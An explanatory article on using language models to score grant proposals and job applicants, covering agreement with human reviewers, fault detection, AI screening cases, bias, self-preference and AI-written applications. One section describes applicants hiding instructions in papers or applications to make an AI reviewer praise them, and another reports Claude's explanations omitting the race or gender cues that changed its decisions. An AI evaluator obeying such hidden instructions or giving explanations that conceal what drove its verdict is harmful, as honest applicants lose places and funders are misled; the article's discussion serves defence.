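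An **AI evaluator** is a large language model that scores, ranks or screens proposals or applicants. It can reject weak cases before anyone reads them, give human reviewers an assessment to consider, or make the decision itself. These roles need different abilities, since spotting an application with no research plan is much easier than choosing between two good ones. A mistaken assessment also does less harm if a person can overrule it.

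### One manager's verdicts and Claude's

The most detailed public comparison of human and AI verdicts in AI safety comes from the small fund whose manager often learned more from looking into applicants than from reading their applications. In its first round, in 2026, the fund had between $50,000 and $150,000 for research on corrigibility, roughly an AI system's disposition to accept and support human correction. The manager read each application and rated it very promising, promising or not promising. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then assessed 93 of the applications separately. It worked from an early draft of the manager's written criteria, researched each applicant's background and explained its verdict.

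The two verdicts matched in 73% of cases. The manager published only percentages, but they are detailed enough to give the number of each kind of disagreement. The table below also assumes that the manager's verdicts on these 93 applications followed the split for the whole round, which was about 75% not promising, 15% promising and 10% very promising.

| Manager's first verdict | Claude: very promising | Claude: promising | Claude: not promising | Total |
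|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very promising | 4 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Promising | 1 | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| Not promising | 0 | 9 | 61 | 70 |
| Total | 5 | 17 | 71 | 93 |

In 19 cases, about one in five, the manager and Claude disagreed on whether an application was promising at all. The manager gives 21%, slightly more than the total from the published breakdown. No application got "very promising" from one and "not promising" from the other.

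The manager pointed out that rating every application "Not Promising" would have agreed with the verdicts more often than Claude did. That rule would have matched 70 of the 93 verdicts, or 75%. As with very selective panels, raw agreement is high mainly because most applications fail, and a reviewer following the rule would never find anything to fund.

**Cohen's kappa** measures agreement beyond chance:

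kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two evaluators agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The manager rated about 25% of the applications promising or better, and Claude about 24%. If each had picked that many at random, they would have agreed on 63.3% of applications. They agreed on 79.6%, so kappa is (0.796 − 0.633) / (1 − 0.633), or 0.44. With only 93 applications, the true figure could be from about 0.2 to 0.7. If "promising" and "very promising" count as different verdicts, Claude's kappa falls to about 0.32 and the rock's stays at 0.

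By the same measure, the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 reached about 0.35, so Claude matched the manager at least roughly as well as one expert committee matched another. But Claude had help that the committees lacked, because it was applying the manager's own criteria and could see the manager's email replies to applicants, which sometimes hinted at the manager's opinion. A colleague with the same criteria and emails might have agreed with the manager more closely than Claude did.

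The manager reread the disputed applications along with Claude's reasons. When Claude seemed to have missed something important, the manager added notes to the criteria and ran the assessment again with a stronger model.

| First verdicts | Manager adopted Claude's verdict | Claude's verdict changed to the manager's | No agreement, manager overruled Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager promising, Claude not promising | 8 | 1 | 1 |
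| Manager not promising, Claude promising | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The manager adopted Claude's verdict in 12 of the 19 disputes, so the exercise changed about 13% of all the first verdicts. Claude's reasons persuaded the manager, but nobody yet knows whether they were right. The four cases in which Claude's verdict changed are also only weak evidence that the manager was right, because the manager had rewritten the instructions before the second run.

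Claude's explanations revealed some of its weaknesses. It often gave applicants credit when it could run their software and confirm claims such as how many tests the code passed. The manager was worried about a different kind of deception, in which applicants hide a superficial grasp of the subject. In two of the disputes left at the end, Claude still favoured established academics whose references to the manager's work seemed shallow to the manager.

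The checking took about 13 hours, or eight minutes per application, and the manager did other things during much of that time. The manager recorded a verdict before seeing Claude's, so Claude couldn't influence it. MATS mentors lacked this safeguard. But the comparison couldn't catch errors that the manager and Claude shared. In most of the 61 or so cases where both said "not promising", the manager moved on.

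### From a proposal to a score

An AI evaluator receives the task, the rubric and the proposal as one long text, and writes its reply a small piece at a time. At each step, the model calculates how likely each possible next piece is and draws one, usually with some randomness. When it reaches the score, it might assign a 70% probability to a 4 and 30% to a 5. A single run returns only one of these scores, but the average of many runs would approach 4.3, which is more informative about where the proposal stands.

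The comments that the model writes before giving a score also affect the score. Two runs may end with different scores if one begins with a doubt about the budget and the other with praise for the method. Researchers can also vary the wording of the instructions slightly between runs, so that the result doesn't depend on one phrase.

The benefit of averaging repeated runs depends on how much the runs differ. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) measured the reliability of repeated runs on British grant proposals. Reliability was only 0.14 when the model read the whole proposal at once, and 0.50 when it reviewed groups of sections separately. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging ten runs would raise these figures to about 0.62 and 0.91.

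But averaging ten runs of one model can't remove a bias that every run shares, such as one toward confident prose.

Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, found that AI scores were higher than reviewers' scores and much closer together. In one funding call, reviewers' average scores had a mean of 4.37 and a standard deviation of 0.82 on a scale from 1 to 6, while the best model's scores had a mean of 4.70 and a standard deviation of 0.29. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, rejecting every proposal that scored below 4 would remove about a third of them by the reviewers' scores and fewer than 1% by the model's. Funders should therefore compare proposals by rank or rescale the AI scores.

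More recent models also seem to use too narrow a range of scores when they mark students' work. A Cambridge-led project, OpRaise, tested versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on 761 psychology essays from three British universities. According to 24 Kanal, the models marked weak essays more generously than lecturers did and strong ones more harshly. They were least accurate near grade boundaries, where small errors matter most. A funder could correct the narrow range by rescaling AI scores to match its reviewers' scores, but this would not correct any errors in the ranking.

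### Do AI scores match reviewers' scores?

Thelwall and his colleagues had the largest set of proposals. UKRI gave them 2,267 applications, with the original reviewers' scores, from four open calls in 2023, two in the social sciences and two in engineering and physical sciences. To keep the applications confidential, the researchers worked on a secure system without internet access. They tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Google's Gemma 3 27B performed best, with its scores averaged over ten runs for each proposal.

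They measured agreement by rank correlation, which compares the order of the proposals and ignores the size of the scores.

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemma and the reviewers' average | 0.26 |
| Gemma and a single reviewer | 0.19 |
| Two reviewers | 0.24 |
| Gemma and the panel members' average | 0.17 |
| Gemma and a single panel member | 0.14 |
| Two panel members | 0.38 |

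Gemma was somewhat worse than a single human reviewer, who is not very reliable either. Its scores had a correlation of 0.19 with one reviewer's scores, compared with 0.24 between two reviewers. Gemma looks better than a reviewer in the first and third rows only because its scores are compared there with an average of several reviewers, which contains less noise than one reviewer's score, so anyone's scores will correlate better with it. A single reviewer would have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of three others, compared with Gemma's 0.26.

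Gemma did much worse than the panel. However, panel members had read the same reviews before scoring, which probably brought their scores closer together. They also scored only proposals that reviewers had rated fairly highly, and narrowing the range of proposals in this way lowers correlations. Gemma had neither the reviews nor most of the application, because the researchers received only the sections on vision and approach. It scored criteria such as the team's ability and the budget without seeing the relevant sections.

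Thelwall and colleagues also calculated that using Gemma's scores to choose the better of two proposals would match the order of the reviewers' average scores 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing at random.

The other large test used much older proposals. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, rescored 142 applications from the Swedish competition that Wennerås and Wold made famous. They gave the models the council's three criteria and a description of each score from 0 to 4. For the research question, for instance, a 2 meant it was clear and interesting, and a 4 meant it was clear and original for 1994. The prompt repeated the year so that the models wouldn't mark proposals down for being out of date.

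The average correlation between a model's scores and the experts' was 0.22. Gemma reached 0.33 when it read only titles and summaries and 0.24 when it read full proposals. When two expert panels scored the same application, their scores correlated at 0.62, but this is based on only 26 applications, and the true figure could be as low as 0.32.

Oddly, a model can judge a proposal as well from its summary as from the full text. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the models were guessing from patterns in the text, perhaps because experts tend to like certain topics and methods. The models even rated applicants' competence, although the researchers had removed personal information and supplied only the proposal. Even if such guesses are right more often than chance, they may not give a funder a reason to reject a particular proposal.

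Both studies used models that a funder could run privately on modest equipment. Claude and the other leading commercial models are much larger and may well do better, although Sandström and Thelwall cite earlier work suggesting that size makes little difference in academic evaluation. In the British study, two models that reason at length before answering did worse than Gemma. The results are a reasonable guide for funders that can't send confidential proposals to an outside company, but a weaker one for AI safety funders that can.

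### Can a model find what is wrong with a proposal?

An AI system's score can match the human reviewers' score for the wrong reasons, so Thorne and colleagues tested whether AI reviews criticised faults planted in proposals. They took six real computing proposals to Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and added 42 kinds of fault, one at a time. For example, they inflated the budget, removed a key person, shortened the timeline or deleted the explanation of an acronym.

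They compared three ways of using the same model. In the first, it reviewed the whole proposal at once. In the second, it reviewed four groups of sections separately. In the third, it imitated a panel by playing five reviewers, including a cost analyst and a sceptic about methods, who wrote reviews and ranked each other's. The model then played a chair who combined the reviews.

| Method | Average detection score | Reliability of repeated runs |
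|---|---|---|
| Whole proposal | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Groups of sections | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Imitation panel | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Overall, the reviews found about 21% of the faults. The imitation panel cost the most to run and did no better than a single review. Its members were all the same model playing different roles, so they probably tended to miss the same faults.

The section-by-section method looks best, but it also gave scores about 1.2 points lower than the other methods. A reviewer who complains about more things will mention more real faults by accident. Thorne and colleagues interpret the low scores as a sign that the reviewer is more critical and accurate. They may be right, but a good test would also count how often each method criticised something that was fine.

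How well the models detected a fault depended heavily on its type. Their average score was 0.41 when a proposal no longer fitted the call and 0.06 when the writing was unclear. They never noticed changes to acronyms, probably because they are good at working out what an unclear passage means. Human reviewers often complain about such writing. The test of fit was slightly different because the researchers edited the funding call instead of the proposal.

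With a detection rate of 21%, an AI review that finds no serious flaw is poor evidence that a proposal has none. An AI safety funder should be especially careful about relying on such a review when the possible flaw is that the research could do harm, a kind of flaw the researchers didn't test for. The rate doesn't prove that the AI reviews were worse than human ones, because the researchers report no rate for human reviewers given the same altered proposals, and busy people also miss flaws.

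### Rejecting the weakest proposals

The La Caixa Foundation in Barcelona, which distributes €145 million a year for research, uses AI to screen applications to one of its biomedical programmes. *AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals* describes an algorithm that looks for immature projects and suggests that a human overseer remove them. Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a digest of a news report, says that the foundation combines three algorithms and trained them on successful past applications. The digest also gives figures for one round.

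| Stage | Applications |
|---|---|
| Received | 714 |
| Flagged by the algorithms | 122 |
| Flagged, then reinstated by human reviewers | 46 |
| Rejected after the human check | 76 |
| Sent to specialist reviewers | 638 |
| Funded | 34 |

Science|Business, a news service on research policy, likewise reports that the AI flagged about one in six applications and that two people checked each one. It adds that the foundation's evaluators are sceptical.

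The human reviewers reinstated 38% of the flagged applications, so their check matters, but it also uses up much of the time saved. According to Sandström and Thelwall, the foundation rejects a proposal only if the AI and both human reviewers judge it weak, and every other proposal gets three detailed reviews. The 76 rejections therefore saved 228 detailed reviews, but checking the 122 flagged applications took 244 quick ones. The foundation saves time only if a quick review takes less than about 93% as long as a detailed one, which it presumably does.

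None of this shows how many good proposals the foundation lost. About 5% of the applications that reached specialist reviewers won funding, so if the 76 rejected before that stage had been of average quality, about four of them would have won. The foundation could find out by sending a random sample of flagged applications to full review without telling the specialists which ones they were. It would need to do this over several rounds, because winners are rare.

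A British case went further, with no human check before rejection. CRANE, a cybersecurity research network led by Oxford University's computer science department, has £6 million of public money, according to ITPro's *New research network launched to bolster UK's cybersecurity*. In summer 2026 it invited proposals on topics including the integrity of AI systems and collaboration between people and AI, so this is the case closest to AI safety. CRANE's *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems* offered about £580,000 in total and up to £50,000 per project. That page told applicants that a panel would prioritise proposals in September, but didn't mention any use of AI in assessing them.

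Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) revealed that AI had rejected half of the applications before anyone read them. Academics protested, and ten days later Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that the CRANE network would review all the applications again. If CRANE publishes how the rejected half fared in the second review, it will provide the kind of evidence La Caixa's screening lacks.

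The number of good proposals a screen loses depends mainly on how many proposals it removes. The table shows how many of the reviewers' top tenth of proposals a screen would remove. It assumes that the model's scores have a correlation of 0.26 with reviewers' average scores, as Gemma's did, and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve. For the human reviewer, it uses the correlation of 0.34 estimated earlier.

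| Screening method | Top proposals lost if it rejects the lowest sixth | Top proposals lost if it rejects the lowest half |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 17% | 50% |
| AI, correlation 0.26 | 7% | 32% |
| One human reviewer, correlation 0.34 | 5% | 26% |

These figures show how the two policies differ, but they don't measure the mistakes of CRANE's system, which may have been better or worse than Gemma. Even with a weak model, removing a sixth of the applications would remove few strong proposals, and a human check would recover some of those. Removing half with the same model would lose about a third of the best. Some of those losses would be the reviewers' mistakes, since their average scores are noisy too. If all their disagreement is noise, Gemma's correlation with real merit would be about 0.38, and a screen that removed half would still lose about 24% of the truly best tenth.

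A screen can check applications against rules instead of predicting their quality. MIT Solve, which supports social entrepreneurs, tested a system based on the older model GPT-4 with reviewers of varying experience. Wagh and Hanna report in *The future of grant making* that AI was most reliable on objective criteria. An AI safety funder could have a model check whether an application includes a budget and falls within the funder's remit, then let applicants correct any mistake. This removes fewer applications than a quality score would, but applicants can easily see whether a rejection was justified.

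### Adding an opinion

An AI evaluator that is slightly worse than a human reviewer can still improve a decision if it makes different mistakes. A funder can estimate the improvement with the merit-plus-error model. Suppose reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24 with one another and at 0.19 with the AI's, only because they all reflect merit. The funder rescales the scores to give each equal weight, then averages them.

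| Who scores the proposal | Correlation of the average with merit |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.38 |
| One reviewer | 0.49 |
| Two reviewers | 0.62 |
| Two reviewers and AI | 0.66 |
| Three reviewers | 0.70 |
| Three reviewers and AI | 0.72 |

Adding the AI to two reviewers gives about half the benefit of adding a third human reviewer, and it costs almost nothing. This suits AI safety funders, since many of their grants depend on the judgment of one or two people. The estimated benefit is too high if the AI shares the reviewers' prejudices, because the statistical model counts shared prejudices as merit.

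Adding a second AI system would help less. Sandström and Thelwall found that different models' scores correlated at 0.34 on average, compared with 0.22 between a model and the experts. The models shared something that the experts did not, and averaging several models would preserve it. Averaging still seemed to improve the match with the experts slightly, though the gain could be due to chance.

AI can probably offer more than a numerical score. Thorne and colleagues asked experienced reviewers to assess individual claims from human and AI reviews of two proposals. Most of the claims were valid, and the AI and human reviews rarely contradicted each other, but the AI reviews focused on compliance issues such as data protection. The reviewers also agreed less with the AI's criticisms than with its praise. A grantmaker who receives ten AI-generated concerns may spend more time dismissing them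 than the AI review saves.

A recent comparison of reviews of academic papers is much more favourable to AI. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard took 134 human reviews of 124 papers and had Claude write a review to match each one. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that another model, GPT-5.5, chose the AI review every time. Three former journal editors read ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review in 87% of their judgements.

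The editors' verdict matters more, since a preference shared by two AI systems may have little to do with quality. But the editors judged only ten pairs, and they judged which review was more useful to read, when a well-written review can still come with a bad decision. The political scientist Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, calls the paper substantial and interesting but argues that it does not support its headline claims. He also had a newer version of Claude review the paper, and that review was largely critical.

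Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a test closer to a real funding decision. The university funder ran an AI system on more than 200 past applications, and the system was as good as generalist reviewers at identifying the ones that had been funded. The AI review took two days and cost about $200, compared with roughly $3,000 for the usual process. If the generalists' scores had helped decide which applications reached the final stage, the comparison favoured the generalists and understates how well the AI did. The AI also recommended a somewhat different shortlist, and nobody knows how the applications that only it favoured would have turned out.

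As with human reviewers, a grantmaker should score an application before seeing the AI's verdict, and can then reread it if the two disagree. On the corrigibility fund's figures, that would mean rereading about one application in five. AI could also point out possible mistakes to a reviewer without giving a score. At the ICLR conference, 27% of the reviewers who accepted AI suggestions changed their reviews, according to Sandström and Thelwall. This shows that they found the suggestions useful, but not that their reviews improved.

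### Letting the system decide

Nearly all these grant studies measure how closely a model agrees with people. A model that agreed perfectly with a panel would repeat the panel's mistakes and biases, so it could still choose weak projects. It could also judge better than the panel and score worse, because every correct disagreement would count against it. Researchers therefore need to know how the projects or applicants turned out, and the strongest attempts to find out come from hiring.

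In one hiring experiment, full automation raised hiring success by about 11 percentage points, but the same algorithm brought no gain when it only assisted the people making the decisions. This may not conflict with the case for AI as an extra opinion, because the calculation above assumed that a funder would average the scores mechanically, whereas people can ignore advice.

Suppose a recruiter and an algorithm disagree about 100 applicants, and the algorithm is right in 60 cases. The recruiter would make 60 correct decisions by always following the algorithm and 40 by always ignoring it. Following it half the time, without knowing when it was right, would give about 50. The recruiter would therefore do best by always following the algorithm, unless they could tell when it was wrong.

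The fund manager who adopted Claude's verdict in 12 of 19 disputes was much more willing to follow advice. Whether that improved the grants depends on how often Claude was right. An employer with thousands of similar hires can measure how often an algorithm is right and decide how much discretion to leave to recruiters, but a funder with a few dozen very different grants can't, so it has less reason to trust either the algorithm or its own decision to overrule it.

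AI can also collect evidence and leave the judgement to people. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel tested this in a 2025 field experiment, *Voice AI in Firms*, with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice system, and human recruiters made the hiring decision in both cases. The AI interviews resulted in 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days.

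These are relative increases that count all the applicants interviewed, so much of the rise in retention reflects more people getting jobs in the first place. The results suggest that recruiters found more suitable people without hiring many who soon left, probably because the AI interviews drew out more of the information recruiters needed. The experiment provides little evidence about whether AI could judge the answers, because the AI was not required to judge them.

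Staying in a customer-service job for a month is also very different from doing good alignment research. An AI interviewer could probably ask every fellowship applicant about a failed experiment and follow up on vague answers. Recognising an original answer is harder, and no experiment on AI safety applicants has tested whether AI can do it. The closest evidence is MATS's crude AI scoring of old résumés, which predicted fellows' later ratings less well than human review did.

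For grants, Thelwall and colleagues think AI might decide alone in exceptional cases, such as emergencies or awards too small to justify experts' time. However, CRANE's applicants objected strongly even though its awards were small by the standards of public research funding. Thelwall and colleagues also suggest AI as a possible alternative to a lottery. Under the assumptions used in the last table, when two proposals had the same average score from three reviewers, the AI would pick the better one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a lottery. But unlike a lottery, an AI evaluator might favor the same kind of proposal every time.

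Part of the objection is about responsibility. The Estonian Research Council plans to test AI on funding applications, and ERR News' *Prorector* reports the concerns of Mari Moora, the University of Tartu's vice-rector for research. Human reviewers must declare conflicts of interest and risk their reputations if they act improperly. Moora argues that applicants may find it harder to understand or challenge a rejection if an AI evaluation affected it. She also wants the council to examine how the system treats unconventional ideas and different research traditions before relying on it.

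UKRI says it will keep human judgement central to every funding decision. It is starting with a retrospective trial that will compare AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. This puts no applicant at risk and could show how many decisions would change. To learn whether the changes would be improvements, the researchers would also need to follow what became of the applicants on whom AI and the panel disagreed.

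## What new unfairness do AI evaluators and AI-written applications bring?

An AI evaluator can agree with reviewers reasonably often and still be unfair to particular applicants. It may react to a name, reward text that resembles its own, follow instructions hidden in a document, or reject the same people at every organisation that uses it. Applicants also write with AI, so it is harder to know what a well-written application shows about them. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary hiring and American science funding, but MATS has published some data of its own.

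### Names, colleges and graduation dates

Researchers usually test a model for demographic bias by giving it the same résumé under different names. In some earlier studies, a short instruction not to discriminate removed nearly all the differences in the model's responses. Karvonen and Marks (2025, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*) found that the differences can come back when the test is more like real hiring.

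Researchers took about 110 real résumés from IT workers, added names that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and asked models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt warned against discrimination. When the prompt included little else, the gaps in interview offers between groups were close to zero. The researchers then added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in one Mistral model. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

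Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. This is the opposite of what many people would expect from research on human employers, but a gap in either direction is a bias if the résumés are identical. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gaps, but removing it left them about the same size.

The gap also depended on the prompt. It disappeared when the commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, but returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An AI safety fellowship would probably describe its mission and tell the model to be selective, so it could miss the gap if it tested the model with a simpler prompt.

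Reading the model's explanations doesn't solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. None of its explanations mentioned either.

A fellowship can get better evidence by running its exact prompt on past applications with the names swapped. Suppose it tests 200 applications and 14 decisions change, 12 in favour of women and two in favour of men. Women then have a 5-percentage-point advantage. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

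Removing names isn't enough, because other details can reveal the same information. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni group to anonymous résumés. Several models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college can also suggest prestige or a region, so race may not explain the whole difference.

Their remedy changes the model's internal calculations instead of its instructions. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and a trait such as race corresponds roughly to a direction among those numbers. The researchers found this direction by comparing the average numbers for texts about Black and white people. They then moved every résumé to the midpoint between the two groups:

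new numbers = old numbers − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

For example, if one group's average position is 3 and the other's is 1, the midpoint is 2. A résumé at 2.8 moves down by 0.8 and one at 1.1 moves up by 0.9, so the two no longer differ along that direction but are otherwise unchanged.

This usually reduced the gaps to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. It also worked when the college was the only hint of race. The models' scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. But the method requires access to the model's internals, so a funder can use it on an open model it runs itself, not on Claude or GPT through an ordinary subscription. It also removes only the traits someone has thought to look for.

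Karvonen and Marks didn't test for age bias, which may be a bigger problem. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten open models a job vacancy and two candidate profiles and asked which candidate to call for an interview. They varied names and graduation dates but kept qualifications the same. The models generally favoured Black, female and younger candidates. Candidates whose graduation dates put them over 45 had callback rates 1.2 to 12.7 points lower than those who seemed to be under 35. In AI safety, such a bias would hurt people who move into the field after a career elsewhere.

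Part of the age gap comes from post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Post-training widened the gap by an average of 3.6 points across the ten models, and the gap grew in eight of them. It also made the models better at matching candidates to jobs. The fit between a candidate's skills, job titles and degree and the vacancy explained 16.5% of the variation in the finished models' decisions, compared with 9.3% for the raw models. An employer who used a raw model to avoid this added bias would therefore get worse decisions.

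### When every organisation uses a similar model

An unfair employer does less harm if applicants can go elsewhere. Bone and colleagues cite a large American study that sent fictitious applications to employers. On average, employers were about 2% less likely to call back Black applicants than white ones, but the gap varied widely among employers. If they all used similar models to evaluate applicants, the same people might be rejected everywhere.

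To measure this risk, Bone and colleagues counted the candidates whom at least nine of the ten models would usually reject. These made up 5.6% of candidates with the raw models and 17.3% with the finished models. With the finished models, the rate averaged 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones.

The gap of almost 6 points between older and younger candidates is much clearer evidence of unfairness than the rise from 5.6% to 17.3%. Each candidate competed against one other, so any given evaluator would reject about half of them. If ten evaluators tossed coins, at least nine would reject the same candidate about 1% of the time, but if they always agreed, this would happen about 50% of the time, even if every decision were correct. Most of the extra agreement between the finished models also seems to be about qualifications.

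Different language models also make many of the same mistakes, as Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Suppose three AI safety organisations each use a screen that wrongly rejects 20% of strong applicants. If the screens' errors are independent, all three reject only 0.8% of strong applicants. If the organisations use the same model in the same way and it repeats its errors, all three reject the same 20%. Each organisation's error rate is the same in both cases, so none could discover the difference by checking only its own decisions.

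This undermines one of the better defences of inconsistent human review, that different panels at least make different mistakes. If the organisations used different rubrics, their errors would probably be less alike. Using different models would also help, but perhaps not much, since models' scores for Swedish grant proposals agreed more with each other than with the experts' scores.

A safeguard that takes little staff time is to have people read a random tenth of the applications that the model rejects. If three organisations with the same screen did this independently, people at one or more of them would read applications from 27% of the strong applicants rejected by the model.

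### Does AI prefer its own writing?

An AI evaluator may favour text written by itself or a similar model over equally good text by others, a tendency called **self-preference**. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested this with 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. They had models write a new opening summary for each résumé, based on the rest of its content. They then gave each model only its own summary and the human-written one, and asked it to choose the stronger.

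Xu and colleagues report that larger models chose their own summaries more often than human ones, by 67 to 82 percentage points after adjustment for features of the writing such as length, tone and vocabulary. A difference of 82 points means that a model would choose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time.

These adjustments can't capture everything that makes a summary good, so the researchers also asked people to judge a smaller set. When these judges preferred the human-written summary, the three models tested still chose their own summaries.

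The results for pairs of models were more mixed. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of two rivals, but after the same adjustments the differences were only 12% and 15.5%. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. Much of what looks like self-preference may therefore be a preference for AI-style prose in general. GPT-5.5 chose Claude's paper reviews over human ones every time, which fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, an applicant who writes without AI is at a disadvantage whichever model the evaluator uses.

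Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting for 24 occupations. Candidates who wrote their summaries with the evaluator's own model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written summaries. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

They then tried two remedies. One was to instruct the evaluator to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. The other was to take a majority vote among the evaluator and two much smaller models that showed little self-preference.

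| Evaluator | No remedy | Instruction to ignore the source | Vote with two small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The vote reduced the bias more but isn't necessarily a better way to choose people. Replacing the two small models with coin tosses would also halve the bias, from 82% to 41% for GPT-4o, and would make the decisions worse. Before using such a vote, an employer would need to know how well the small models judge candidates.

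The experiment probably overstates the effect on a full application. The summaries had a median length of 50 words, and a model that was also given someone's experience and test results would have more information to base its score on. The models are also old by 2026 standards. An AI safety funder could check its own system by having AI rewrite some past proposals without changing their content and seeing whether the scores rise. If they do, the funder could have one model put every proposal into the same plain style before scoring, though the rewriting might lose or distort an unusual idea.

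### Instructions hidden from the human reader

An AI evaluator receives the funder's instructions and the applicant's text together, and it can confuse the two. A dishonest applicant can exploit this by adding an instruction to judge the work favourably, hidden so that a person wouldn't notice it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding such messages in 17 research papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. One co-author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who leave the job to AI. This defence is weak, because an author could set the same trap by telling the AI to include a harmless marker in its review. A hidden request for praise also benefits the author if nobody notices it.

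The harm from hidden instructions in an application depends on how much power the AI has over the decision. The corrigibility fund's manager looked for such instructions, found none, and pointed out that they wouldn't have changed the grants, because Claude was only checking the manager's own verdicts. They would matter far more in a system like CRANE's, where AI rejected half of the applications before anyone read them. If they worked there, an honest applicant would lose a place to a cheat without anyone knowing.

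Funders can make it harder for applicants to sway the model with hidden instructions by giving it only the text that a human reader would see, having a person read any application the model rates unusually highly, and telling applicants that they will disqualify anyone who tries. No filter catches every attempt, so funders should also not let the model make the final decision.

Applicants can also openly tailor their applications to an AI evaluator's preferences, such as Claude's tendency to give credit for code it could run. The corrigibility fund's manager noticed that poor AI-written applications tended to list many successful tests but contain little insight. An applicant who knows what the model rewards can add more of it without improving the research. People game human reviewers in the same way, but with a widely used model they have only one evaluator to learn, and they can test drafts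 on it before applying.

### What does a polished application prove?

A tailored application used to be informative partly because it took effort. Suppose a suitable applicant needs two hours to write one, an unsuitable applicant needs six, and either would spend up to four hours for the chance of getting the job. Only the suitable applicant will write one. Economists call effort that reveals quality in this way a signal. If AI cuts the time to ten minutes for both, both will apply and the employer will learn nothing from the tailoring.

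*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short projects. Before AI writing tools were common, an application one standard deviation more tailored to the job than average improved the applicant's chance of being hired as much as asking for $26 less, when typical bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted who would complete the job successfully. After the tools spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted success.

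They then used the older data to simulate a market in which written applications reveal nothing. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, because real applications still contain some information.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same website, so its results aren't fully independent. In April 2023, the website gave some members a button that wrote a tailored cover letter for them. People who had previously written the least tailored letters improved the most, which made everyone's letters more alike. The correlation between tailoring and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It fell even for letters people wrote without the button, presumably because employers couldn't tell them apart from the AI-written ones.

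Employers relied more on work history instead. The correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores on the website rose by 22%, which may favour established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or in the number of jobs completed. This is consistent with the simulation, since employers could hire the same number of people but choose less able ones.

AI safety organisations could respond in the same way, by giving more weight to references and known names. Good writers with no contacts would then lose one of their few ways to stand out, and the field would become harder to enter even though AI had made applications easier to write. Work tests and conversations about the proposal would give outsiders a better chance. The corrigibility fund's manager, for example, held video calls with the finalists who were hardest to judge. But calls take time,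 so they can't replace the first round of reading.

Employers can still learn something from AI-assisted applications. Most people on Freelancer.com submitted the automatically generated letter with little or no change, but the same person was more likely to get an offer when they spent longer editing. They may have spent longer on jobs that suited them, which would also be useful for an employer to know.

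### Do AI-written proposals contain less original ideas?

AI may also affect what applicants propose. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, PNAS, August 2026) studied about 5,700 confidential proposals from two American universities to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) or National Institutes of Health (NIH), and 131,000 public grants from those agencies.

They estimated AI use from the words in each abstract. To see which words AI makes more frequent, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2021, before such tools were common. They measured distinctiveness by how far an abstract's content was from everything the same agency had funded the year before. They compared each researcher's proposals and grants with others by the same researcher, so general differences between AI users and non-users can't explain the results.

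The table shows what changed as AI use rose from a low level (the 25th percentile) to a high one (the 75th).

| | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of grants, in percentile points | About 5 lower | About 4 lower |
| Chance that a proposal wins funding | No clear difference | About 4 percentage points higher |
| Early publications from a grant | No clear difference | About 5% more |

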